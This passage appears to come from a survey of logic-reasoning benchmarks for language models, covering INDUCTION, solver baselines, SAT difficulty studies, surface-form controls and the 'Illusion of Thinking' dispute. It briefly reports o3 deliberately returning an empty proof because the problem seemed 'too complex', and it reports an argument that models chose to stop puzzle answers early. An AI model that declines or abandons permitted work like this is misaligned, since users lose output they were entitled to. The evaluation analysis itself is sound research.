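In ABD, a model can always copy the default's condition, an answer that holds in any world. INDUCTION, the related benchmark by Batzoglou, has no such safe answer. Every object in every world has a label, and a formula fails if it mislabels even one. A formula can label every object correctly by coincidence, so Batzoglou also tests correct formulas on new worlds.

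### A rule and a list that both fit

Suppose a world has the objects a, b, c and d, with P = {a, b}, Q = {a, c} and R = {(a, b), (b, a), (b, c), (c, d), (d, a), (d, b)}. Objects a and d are labelled. One formula that fits is "every R-successor of x is in P":

∀y (R(x, y) → P(y))

Another describes the labelled objects one at a time. Object a is in both P and Q, and d is in neither:

(P(x) ∧ Q(x)) ∨ (¬P(x) ∧ ¬Q(x))

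A second world separates them. It has three objects, a, b and c, with P = {a}, Q = {a, b} and R = {(a, b), (b, a), (c, a)}.

| Formula | Size | Marks in the first world | Marks in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every R-successor is in P | 9 | a, d | b, c |
| In both P and Q, or in neither | 13 | a, d | a, c |
| Some R-successor is in P | 8 | a, b, d | b, c |

If the planted formula is "every R-successor is in P", the correct labels in the second world are b and c, and the list gets a and b wrong. But the first world doesn't show which formula the generator used. If it had planted "both or neither", the rule about R-successors would have failed instead.

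INDUCTION discards problems that a simple formula without quantifiers can solve, so this list would not work on the problems that remain, but models write much longer lists. In one problem, the planted formula has 15 nodes and means "every S-successor of x has an R-successor in Q". GPT-5.2 fitted all the labels with a 370-node formula that branches on incidental properties of the worlds in the prompt.

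### Three versions of the task

| Version | Problems | A formula is correct when |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation | 375 | it marks exactly the labelled objects in every world |
| Contrastive | 200 | it marks exactly the labelled objects in every positive world, and makes at least one mistake in every negative world |
| Missing facts | 200 | in each world, some completion of the hidden facts makes it mark exactly the labelled objects |

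The labels in a negative world come from a shortcut that fits all the positive worlds. For example, the three-object world could be a negative world with a and c labelled. The checker rejects "both or neither" because it reproduces those labels exactly. The rule about R-successors passes because it marks b and c instead.

The version with missing facts hides 20% of the facts about R and S, or 20% of the facts about R alone in its harder problems. A wrong rule can pass the check when facts are missing. If R(b, a) is hidden in the first world, the checker may treat it as false. Object b then has no R-successor in P, so the wrong rule "some R-successor is in P" holds for only a and d, as required.

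The planted formulas come from a library of about 200 templates. For the full-observation problems, the generator chooses worlds that eliminate rival formulas, as in ABD, but takes the rivals from a fixed pool of about 1,500.

### Capping the size of the formula

INDUCTION reports two scores for each version. One is the share of problems with a correct formula. The other also requires

size(φ) ≤ size(φ*) + 25

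where φ is the model's formula and φ* is the planted one.

A cap on formula size is useful because a short formula is much less likely to fit by luck. The hardest full-observation problems have ten worlds of 8 to 12 objects, or about 100 labels, which can be assigned in 2^100 (about 10^30) ways. The templates for rules with two nested quantifiers produce only 1,254 different formulas. If one of these fits all the labels, it is probably the planted formula or something close to it in meaning. But the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with size. At a few hundred nodes, there are far more formulas than ways to assign the labels, and some formula will fit almost any pattern.

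A cap of 25 extra nodes is lenient. Many planted formulas have around 15 nodes, so a formula of 40 nodes can pass, and that is long enough to list a few cases. The planted formula is also not always the shortest that fits. In one problem it has 20 nodes, and Grok 4.1 Fast found a correct formula with 12.

Size is also a crude measure of simplicity. Sun and Saparov had three annotators choose the best and most concise of three hypotheses for each of 100 problems in English. Their measure, which rewards hypotheses that explain many observations, matched the majority's choice 79% of the time. A rule based on length matched it 51% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

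### Results on the worlds in the prompt

Batzoglou tested 14 models, including these six:

| Model | Full observation | within cap | Contrastive | within cap | Missing facts | within cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 32.0% | 79.0% | 76.0% | 93.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 33.9% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
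| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.9% | 79.5% | 75.5% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Grok 4 has the best full-observation score, even though it returned no usable formula for about 11% of those problems, which count as failures. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have equal full-observation scores without the cap, but GPT-5.4 scores much higher with it. On problems with missing facts, GPT-5.4 was almost always correct, but nearly a third of its correct formulas exceeded the cap.

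The long formulas are less justified in INDUCTION than in ABD, where the prompt prioritized the number of exceptions over simplicity. INDUCTION's prompt includes the instruction to "avoid redundant conjuncts and case-splitting", so a model that returns a formula with 370 nodes either did not follow that instruction or failed to find a shorter formula.

### Results on new worlds

For each full-observation problem, Batzoglou generated five held-out worlds and labelled them with the planted formula. A correct formula that was at most one node larger than the planted one usually matched these worlds too, while larger formulas usually did not:

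| Model | Held-out worlds matched, near planted size | Held-out worlds matched, larger |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 84.6% | 73.3% |

Gemini 3.1 looks like an exception, but it wrote only about three correct formulas in the larger group.

Part of this difference arises because the group near the planted size includes answers identical to the planted formula. These answers cannot fail, because the planted formula also produced the held-out labels. Most of GPT-5.4's formulas in this group were the same size as the planted formula or one node larger, so many may be identical to it.

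Differences in problem difficulty could also explain the link between formula length and failure. A hard problem might lead models both to write long formulas and to miss the rule, even if the length itself didn't contribute to the failure. To test this, Batzoglou took problems that at least two models had solved, left out exact copies of the planted formula, and compared a compact formula with a bloated one for the same problem. The compact formulas matched 86.9% of the held-out worlds, and the bloated ones matched 12.5%. The compact formula did better in 92% of these problems and worse in 3%.

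Both formulas in each pair were written for the same prompt and tested on the same held-out worlds, so problem difficulty cannot explain the difference. But the formulas came from different models, so differences in model skill could explain it. In a regression that adjusted for both model and problem, each extra node was still associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in held-out matches.

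In *Hypothesis Frontier*, the later paper whose simplifier shortened valid formulas, Batzoglou compared pairs of formulas from the same model for the same problem, on two sets of full-observation problems. The shorter formula matched 19.9 percentage points more held-out worlds on one set and 7.3 more on the other. But when both formulas were larger than the planted one, the shorter formula did no better (differences of −1.5 and −3.3 points, neither clearly different from zero). A formula of 60 nodes is therefore no more trustworthy than one of 200 if the planted rule has 15. Small size is useful evidence mainly because a formula no larger than the planted one has usually captured the rule.

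### "Every neighbour" and "some neighbour"

When models fail, they often replace a condition on all of an object's neighbours with a condition on one of them. A planted formula might say that every R-successor of x has an S-successor in P:

∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ P(z)))

The model answers that x has some R-successor in P:

∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y))

Batzoglou counted these errors in the version with missing facts. GPT-5.2 gave 74 answers that were wrong or too large on problems whose planted formula contains "every", and 81.1% of those answers used only "some". The share was 73.9% for Gemini 3 and 70.4% for Grok 4. All three models scored between 86% and 93% within the cap on problems whose planted formula used only "some", but between 15% and 25% on those that mixed "some" and "every".

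In one of these errors, the planted formula required every S-successor of x to have an S-successor in Q. GPT-5.2 instead gave a formula with three alternative cases, each requiring particular neighbours with particular properties. It was 46 nodes larger than the planted formula.

The prompt may have encouraged this error. It ends with a sample answer to show the output format, and that sample is ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)), the formula Batzoglou uses to illustrate the mistake. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned exactly this formula for a problem about all of an object's R-successors, and it was wrong in all three worlds. A model that cannot find a formula may copy the sample. Rerunning the problems with a sample answer that uses a universal quantifier would show how many of these errors come from the prompt. Some would probably remain, since GPT-5.2's long list of cases was not copied from the sample.

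### When the evidence fits too many rules

In the contrastive version, a formula can be correct on the original problem and still fail on most new worlds. GPT-5.4 solved 79.0% of the problems, but its correct formulas matched only 12.1% of new positive worlds when the formulas were close in size to the planted formula, and 1.9% when they were larger. No model's correct formulas matched more than 17%.

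In one problem, the planted formula has 18 nodes and two nested quantifiers. GPT-5.2 answered "x is in Q or has an R-successor", and Grok 4 answered "x is in P or has an R-successor". Both answers have 8 nodes and are correct by the rules of the task, but they don't mean the same thing.

The earlier argument about coincidence does not apply here because the generator does not choose the positive worlds at random. It deliberately keeps two to four rival formulas that fit all of these worlds, so that the negative worlds can eliminate them. Other rivals that nobody listed remain after these are eliminated. A negative world is also a weak test, since a formula passes if it is wrong about at least one object.

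Scores on one family of planted formulas are another example. A formula in this family is true of x, roughly, when x is linked to everything that some member of P or Q is linked to. GPT-5.4 solved 93.5% of the contrastive problems in this family within the cap, but none of the full-observation problems. The published percentages imply that there were only about 13 full-observation problems, and some of their worlds may have been larger, but the gap is still large. Batzoglou accepts that contrastive scores do not measure whether a model found the planted rule.

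Even on full observation, the held-out labels come from the planted formula, so a different but reasonable rule counts as wrong. In the first world above, "both or neither" is a sensible description of the labelled objects. A scientist can test a hypothesis against new observations of nature, but in INDUCTION the correct labels depend on a template that the designer chose. The held-out score therefore measures both whether a model avoids rules that fit by coincidence and whether it favours the kinds of rule in the library.

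### What a search program can do

Batzoglou also gave the problems to programs that use Z3 but no language model. The general-purpose program starts with a formula with blanks. Its quantifiers (at most two) and a small tree of *ands* and *ors* are fixed, and Z3 fills in the ends of the branches with expressions such as P(y) or ¬R(x, z). Each label constrains how Z3 can fill them in. If the constraints are satisfiable, Z3's solution gives a formula that fits all the labels. When facts are missing, Z3 fills those in as well.

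| Program | Full observation | Contrastive | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose search | 48.8% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Search specialised for full observation | 65.9% | – | – |

Each program had up to 30 minutes per problem. The general-purpose program matched or beat nearly every language model on all three versions, and the specialised one beat them all on full observation.

So systematic search through small formulas is enough for a high score. We can still learn something from the models' answers, just as we learn something from whether a person can multiply large numbers unaided, even though a program can do it too. But the result undermines any claim that finding a formula takes insight, particularly when facts are missing. Z3 solved all 200 of those problems, partly by choosing convenient values for the hidden facts.

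The specialised program did better because its author designed it to first try the shapes that are common among the planted formulas, such as "every neighbour has a neighbour in P". The general-purpose program also had help from an extra pass restricted to two patterns of quantifiers, which solved 57 of its full-observation problems. Without that pass, it would have scored about 34%.

Knowing the right shapes mattered even more on new worlds. In Batzoglou's later paper, the two programs worked on a set of 300 full-observation problems:

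| Program | Correct on shown worlds | Also correct on every held-out world | Median size of correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose search | 41.3% | 14.0% | 33 |
| Specialised search | 59.7% | 54.3% | 16 |

About a third of the general-purpose program's correct formulas held in new cases, compared with about nine tenths of the specialised program's. Both programs use the same solver, and they differ mainly in that the specialised one was given the designer's preferences. A language model that happened to share those preferences, or had learned them from published INDUCTION problems, would gain the same advantage without reasoning any better.

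### Giving the model a checker

*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, August 2026) combines a language model with exact checking and symbolic search. The model proposes a formula φ, and a program lists every object that φ wrongly marks or wrongly leaves out. Another program then tries to repair φ. It might add a condition r that excludes the wrongly marked objects, giving φ ∧ r, or a condition e that covers the missing ones, giving φ ∨ e. The best formula so far goes into the next prompt with its remaining errors, for up to six rounds.

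In one run, Grok 4.3 began with "x has an S-successor in P", which wrongly marked 7 objects and missed 10. The repair program changed it to "x has an S-successor that has an S-successor in P", which missed only 3. The model was then given this version and changed "in P" to "in P or Q", which made the formula fit every label.

On their own, repairs reduced the number of errors in 83% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, but produced a correct formula in only 1% to 8%.

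For comparison, Batzoglou gave the same models the original prompt up to six times and kept the best answer. Hypothesis Frontier solved more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points. These are the results for four models on a deliberately difficult set of 64 full-observation problems:

| Model | First answer | Repeated prompting | Hypothesis Frontier | Held-out, repeated prompting | Held-out, Hypothesis Frontier |
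|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

(The last two columns give the share of all 64 problems for which the final formula was correct on every held-out world.)

The newer models are far better than DeepSeek V4 Pro at fitting the shown worlds, even on their first answer. The held-out scores are much closer together. With Hypothesis Frontier, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 16 more problems than with repeated prompting, but only 3 more of its formulas held in every new world. Grok 4.5 solved 9 more problems but had 4 fewer formulas that held. Hypothesis Frontier had the higher held-out score in eight of the nine comparisons, though often by only a few problems.

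One would expect this from the feedback, because the checker reports errors only on the shown worlds, and a repair such as φ ∨ e adds a case to cover the objects that the formula missed. The loop is therefore very good at turning a nearly correct formula into one that fits the shown worlds, whether or not the formula is close to the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct formulas averaged 256 nodes before simplification and 197 after.

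Occasionally a long formula contained a short rule. In an example Batzoglou picked as an extreme case, the simplifier cut a formula from 762 nodes to 16 without changing any prediction on the shown worlds. The shorter formula matched all five held-out worlds, whereas the original had matched none.

The results were similar when the specialised Z3 program ran first and a language model attempted only the problems the program left unsolved. Averaged over five models on the difficult set, the combined total solved was 64.1% with Hypothesis Frontier and 54.1% with repeated prompting. The share correct on every held-out world was almost the same, at 34.1% and 34.4% respectively. A loop like this might do better if it kept one or two of the labelled worlds out of the prompt and the repairs, then used them to choose among the formulas that fitted the rest.

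## Setting difficulty and controlling for surface form

Designers usually make logic problems harder by making them bigger. *SATBench* (2025), for example, varies the number of clauses, and ZebraLogic has small, medium, large and extra-large puzzles, grouped by how many grids a solver must consider. Models tend to do worse on bigger problems. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model they tested, solved 22.5% of the medium ZebraLogic puzzles, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the extra-large ones.

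A bigger problem has a longer prompt, usually takes more search, and often needs a longer answer, so when scores fall as problems grow, the drop could come from any of these. To find out which, a designer has to vary one and hold the others constant.

### Solver effort and clause density

One possible measure of difficulty is solver effort, counted as the number of conflicts, or contradictions that force a SAT solver to backtrack. On random formulas this number varies with clause density, so the two are hard to separate. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separates them by using two families of unsatisfiable formulas that have nearly the same density but require very different amounts of solver work.

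Both families consist of Tseitin formulas, which describe a network of points and links. Each link has a variable that is either on or off, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its links to be on. Every link touches two points, so adding up the "on" links at every point counts each one twice, and the total is always even. If an odd number of points require an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

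A point with links x, y and z that requires an odd count contributes four clauses, one for each combination it rules out:

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z)

Anyone who notices that the clauses together encode a rule about odd and even numbers can refute a formula of any size by counting the odd points. But as Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, the rule is not explicit in the clauses. Ordinary SAT solvers don't use it, so they have to search.

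How long the search takes depends on the shape of the network. In a ladder, a solver can work from one end to the other, with only a few links connecting the finished part to the rest. In an expander, every sizeable group of points has many links to the points outside it, so cutting a few links can't split the network into two large parts. Logicians have proved that refutations by resolution, a rule for merging two clauses that disagree about one variable, grow exponentially with the size of an expander but much more slowly with the size of a ladder.

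Verma's expanders have 2.67 clauses per variable. The ladders have slightly fewer because their four corner points have only two links each. An expander with 18 variables has 48 clauses, for example, and the ladder paired with it has 16 variables and 40 clauses. These are the median numbers of conflicts for the SAT solver Glucose, with a third family for comparison:

| Variables (approximate) | Expander | Ladder | Random unsatisfiable, density 6 |
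|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

At 60 variables, the mean number of conflicts is 51 times higher for expanders than for ladders. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers at that size, by factors of 32 to 227.

### What three models did with these formulas

Verma gave the same 243 formulas to three models and asked only for a verdict:

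| Family | Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random satisfiable | 60 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | 60 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 60 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random unsatisfiable | 60 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole | 3 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander | | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

Llama 3.3 and Mistral did better on the ladders, as solver effort would predict, but Llama 4 did much worse. The pooled gap is +1.7 points (p = 0.74, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four). However, the gaps for the two Llama models run in opposite directions, and each is too large to put down to chance. The shape of the network evidently affected their answers, but not in the way it affected the solver. All three models also did badly on the random unsatisfiable formulas, which were the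 easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose.

This is good evidence that a designer can't assume that formulas hard for a solver are also hard for a model. It is weaker evidence that solver effort is irrelevant. The 51-fold difference appears at 60 variables, but the models' formulas had only 12 to 30, because accuracy on larger ones is too close to zero to compare. Between 12 and 24 variables, expanders cause only about three and a half times as many conflicts as ladders, so a modest effect on the models could have gone unnoticed.

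The verdicts are also hard to interpret. Every expander and ladder formula is unsatisfiable, so the score on them is the share of "unsatisfiable" answers. Llama 4 got every satisfiable random formula right and every unsatisfiable one wrong, as a model would if it always answered "satisfiable". The gap between its ladder and expander scores may therefore reflect response bias rather than any attempt to solve the formulas. Matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas would help and are easy to make. Changing the requirement at one point from odd to even makes the total even, which makes the formula satisfiable without changing the network or the number of clauses.

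None of the three is a reasoning model. Verma also tested a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, but left it out of the main results because 189 of its 243 answers had no readable verdict.

A second experiment measured how much a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote before answering. With a limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), its median answer was 8,385 tokens for expanders and 9,998 for ladders, the opposite of what solver effort would predict. With larger formulas and twice the limit, it wrote more for expanders (19,976 against 17,889), but chance could explain that difference. These medians exclude answers that reached the limit. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, all 28 answers with a verdict reached it.

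*SMTrap* (2026) reports a different pattern for Sudoku and zebra puzzles, where Z3's conflict count tracked the length of reasoning models' answers better than other measures of solver activity. Solver effort may therefore be a useful guide to difficulty for only some kinds of problem, and designers need to check whether theirs is one of them before relying on it.

### Structure at a fixed size

The number of clauses doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. *Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) compared Tseitin families with matched numbers of clauses and found that their difficulty for models could differ substantially. Jiang and Cai suggest using proof complexity, roughly the length of the shortest refutation, to explain why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas. Verma's results are evidence against this explanation, though both studies agree that the number of clauses is not enough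 to predict difficulty. Verma also points out that Jiang and Cai's families varied in number of variables and clause length, so structure was not the only difference between them.

Es-sebbani and colleagues, whose 2-SAT benchmark scores verdicts and assignments separately, chose a problem in which search hardly matters. A clause with two parts is also a pair of *if … then* statements, since (a ∨ b) means that if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, assuming it true leads to its being false and assuming it false leads to its being true. A small example is:

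(¬p ∨ q) ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬p) ∧ (p ∨ r) ∧ (¬r ∨ p)

Suppose a formula contains two chains of implications, one running from "p is true" through "q is true" to "p is false", and the other from "p is false" through "r is true" to "p is true". No assignment can satisfy the formula, because either value of p leads to a contradiction. A generator can make either chain any length, and a solver can still follow both in time proportional to the length of the formula.

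The team's conference slides from July 2026 mention ten reasoning models, while the paper gives detailed results for seven. On these contradictory loops, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.7% with 5 clauses to 40.0% with 100, although the loops don't require hard search. Accuracy also varied greatly between formulas of the same size. With 50 clauses, Qwen3-Next-80B gave a valid assignment for 76.7% of formulas in which some variables have forced values and the rest are easy to fill in. The figure was 61.7% when a single clause connects two otherwise separate groups of variables, and 8.3% when a few free variables determine all the others.

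Some of the researchers' predictions about structure were wrong. At 75 clauses, balanced loops were harder than loops with one long chain and one short chain, the opposite of what they expected, perhaps because a short chain is easy to follow. At other sizes there was no clear difference. Moving the connecting clause to different places in the list also made no significant difference, apparently because many models began by restating the clauses as an unordered set. The researchers had expected a late connecting clause to force models to revise their work.

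*X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that difficulty depends on how a change to a problem affects the space of solutions. The paper turns problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry into formal constraints, then alters the constraints to make new versions. Some changes tighten the problem by adding a condition that removes some solutions. Others restructure it, for example by making one quantity depend on a chain of others. The paper reports that models cope fairly well with tightening but much worse with restructuring.

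In their example of tightening, the model must first count the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and have only prime digits. One added condition requires the sum of the digits to be prime, and another requires that the digits never decrease from left to right. o4-mini remained accurate on all versions as the limits and divisors varied. In their example of restructuring, the model must find which stamps are needed to make every amount in a range, first with two stamp values and then with three. Both o4-mini and GPT-4o became less accurate as this problem grew, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell much faster.

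The contrast is plausible, but these examples don't establish it. Counting numbers and choosing stamps are different tasks, so the difference may have nothing to do with tightening or restructuring. The two categories also overlap, since a digit sum is a new quantity that links all the digits, which Gao and colleagues list as a form of restructuring. Tightening can also make a problem much easier. Twenty-eight numbers answer the original question. Any number divisible by 3 has a digit sum divisible by 3, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself, so the first added condition leaves just one number, 3, and the second changes nothing.

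The main results don't settle the matter either, because they average over all the altered versions. GPT-5's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 98% to 80%, but the average doesn't show which changes were responsible. Grouping the problems by two measures at a time is more useful. Accuracy fell most when the depth of reasoning and the size of the expressions were both high, though few problems had both. Many models stayed accurate when only one measure was high, even if that measure was the solver's running time. A generator that raises one setting at a time could miss the combinations that lower accuracy most.

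### Renaming, reordering and padding

Renaming a formula's variables and shuffling its clauses changes neither its logic nor the length of its shortest refutation. If a model's score changes, the cause must be surface form.

Verma tested this with pigeonhole formulas, which encode the impossible claim that each of several pigeons has its own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. With variables written as numbers, the version for three pigeons and two holes usually begins with (1 ∨ 2), (3 ∨ 4), (5 ∨ 6), where each clause means that one pigeon is in one of the two holes. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses might turn these into (6 ∨ 3), (1 ∨ 4) and (5 ∨ 2), scattered among the other clauses. Verma made 15 scrambled versions of the formula at each of five sizes.

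Llama 3.3 got all five original formulas right but only 6.7% of the scrambled ones. Most likely, it recognised a famous formula from its layout. Without that layout, it went back to answering "satisfiable", as it did for most of the unsatisfiable formulas in the 2-SAT study. Its results on satisfiable formulas that resembled the pigeonhole ones give some support to this explanation. It wrongly called 18.8% of these lookalikes unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random formulas of the same size and density. It still got most of the lookalikes right, so it was not responding to the layout alone.

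Llama 4's accuracy rose from 0% on the originals to 6.7% on the scrambled versions. This doesn't show that Llama 4 is less sensitive to surface form, because its accuracy could not have fallen below 0%.

Verma changed the names and the order together, so either could have caused Llama 3.3's drop. The 2-SAT study by Es-sebbani and colleagues gives some idea of their separate effects. They wrote each formula in six fixed sentence patterns, such as ones about open and closed doors or guests at a party. The choice of pattern made little difference, much like the nonsense words in LogicSkills. Reordering the clauses had a significant effect in every family they tested, though shuffling helped on formulas in which a few free variables determine the rest. A benchmark that always lists clauses in the order its generator made them may therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

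They also padded formulas with unrelated clauses about new variables. This lowered scores on all three satisfiable families, and they conclude that irrelevant clauses act as distractions. A simpler explanation is that the padding adds work, because on a satisfiable formula the model has to give values for the new variables too. On the unsatisfiable loops, the model can ignore the padding, and it made no significant difference.

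In another test, they repeated a set of 50 clauses with new names. The result was about as hard for the models as 100 different clauses, although noticing the repetition would have let them copy the solution from the first half. This does suggest a weakness in reasoning, because the models rarely noticed structure that would have made the task easier.

Zhang, Chen and Chen translated formulas into equivalent problems about networks, but the translated problems are also much longer, so the translation doesn't isolate the effect of surface form.

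### Missing and unfinished answers

A model can also be marked wrong for not finishing its answer. In the 2-SAT study, 30.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers were cut off at the 16,384-token limit, and Es-sebbani and colleagues counted these as incorrect. On the contradictory loops, Phi-4-reasoning-plus was right 32% of the time and wrongly answered "satisfiable" 20% of the time, so nearly half of its answers had no readable verdict. Phi-4-reasoning, an otherwise similar model, was right 39% of the time and gave the wrong answer 33% of the time.

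Phi-4-reasoning did better under the published scoring, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus was right more often among answers with a readable verdict (61% against 54%). The second comparison has its own bias, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus probably finished more of the easy formulas than the hard ones. Still, the ranking of the two models depends on how the designer treats unfinished answers.

Models also sometimes decline to answer. In ProofGrid, o3 returned an empty proof for one problem and commented that it had deliberately omitted the proof because the problem was too complex for the given constraints. The parser recorded this as a notation error. A designer who looked only at error categories would have concluded that o3 needed help with the proof language.

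### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Output limits were at the centre of a public argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. A simulator checked every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In another, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

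Models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this "collapse" as a sign of a fundamental limit on such models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had caused much of the failure. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made the same general objection in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply, and the first version had errors of its own, including an assumption that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step.

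Lawsen's clearest point was that some of the river crossings are impossible. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, so the zeros the models received on those puzzles were no evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, explaining that six pairs need a boat for four. They also noted that the models had mostly begun to fail at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the models still fail when the impossible puzzles are removed.

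A solvability check beforehand would have caught the problem. Six pairs make twelve people, and each person and the boat must be on one of two banks, so there are at most 2^13 = 8,192 positions. A program can visit every position reachable from the start and confirm that none has everyone on the far bank.

The argument about the Tower of Hanoi is less one-sided. Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens, so twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks, but the models had begun to fail at seven or eight, well within the limit. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing an answer with a note about stopping to avoid making the list too long.

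That would explain answers that are correct up to the point where they stop, but not wrong moves near the beginning. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

Their conclusion about a fundamental limit still doesn't follow, because occasional slips can produce the same sudden fall. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, however many disks there are:

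| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This model reasons equally well at every puzzle size, yet its score falls to nearly zero. But slips alone can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river crossing. Lawsen argues that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while other puzzles require a choice among many moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training. Either way, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles.

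Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the tower with fifteen disks, and they usually succeeded, though there were few trials. This shows they knew the method, which is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues had given models the method and asked them to carry it out, and found no improvement. Knowing a method and carrying it out for hundreds of steps are separate abilities, and a designer has to decide which one to test.

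*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) builds checks for these issues into its generator. A solver first finds all the solutions to each problem. The generator skips problems with no solution, and the marker accepts any correct solution when there are several. The generator also estimates how many tokens the answer will take and shrinks the problem until the estimate fits within 85% of the model's token limit. As a result, models with different limits may receive problems of different sizes, and their scores are not directly comparable unless the designer also reports results at sizes every model can handle.

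Work that relies on solvers can still contain an impossible question. The stamp problem that opens X-RAY is to find the smallest number of 5-cent stamps in a set of exactly 20 stamps, worth 1 or 5 cents each, that can make every amount from 1 to 100 cents. Making 4 cents takes four 1-cent stamps, so the whole set is worth at most 84 cents. Gao and colleagues require a solver to confirm that each test problem has exactly one answer, a check that would reject this question as printed.

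### Controls and what they rule out

Most of these controls need only a solver and some extra runs:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solve every problem before the test | Impossible problems, and correct answers missing from the key | Whether a model has room to write the answer |
| Compare the shortest correct answer with the output limit | Problems that no model could finish | Models that use up the limit while reasoning, or stop early |
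| Report right, wrong and missing answers separately | Counting silence as a mistake | Why the model didn't answer |
| Rerun unfinished answers with a higher limit | A limit that was simply too low | Failures at any affordable limit |
| Give each unsatisfiable formula a satisfiable twin | A high or low score that comes from favouring one verdict | Correct verdicts reached by bad reasoning |
| Change the structure while holding size and density fixed | Size or density as the whole explanation | Which feature of the structure matters |
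| Rename variables and shuffle clauses in separate runs | Dependence on a familiar layout | Anything about a model whose score is already near zero |
| Add irrelevant clauses to unsatisfiable formulas | Distraction by irrelevant text, if scores hold up | The effect of extra length, if scores fall |

The renaming test needs enough different formulas, and extra versions of the same formula don't make up for too few. Verma's 80 pigeonhole prompts came from only five formulas. All five showed a drop for Llama 3.3, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all five would go the same way 2 × (1/2)^5 = 6.25% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. A sixth formula with the same result would have lowered this to about 3%.

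## Putting ordinary language back into the test

Renaming a formula's variables changes its surface form, but the model still starts from a formula. Someone reading a contract or a timetable has to decide what each sentence says, which facts matter and what the writer left unstated. In a fully formal test, this work is already done when the model sees the problem, so the test isolates deduction but doesn't measure reading.

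Designers have put ordinary language back in two ways while keeping an answer that a solver can check. They can generate a formula and have a program or a language model write a matching text, or write the text first and formalise it afterwards. Starting from a formula makes the difficulty easy to control but fixes the intended reading in advance. If the text comes first, the model has to find the right reading, and the designer, who must find it too when formalising the text, may get it wrong.

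### Stories made from formulas

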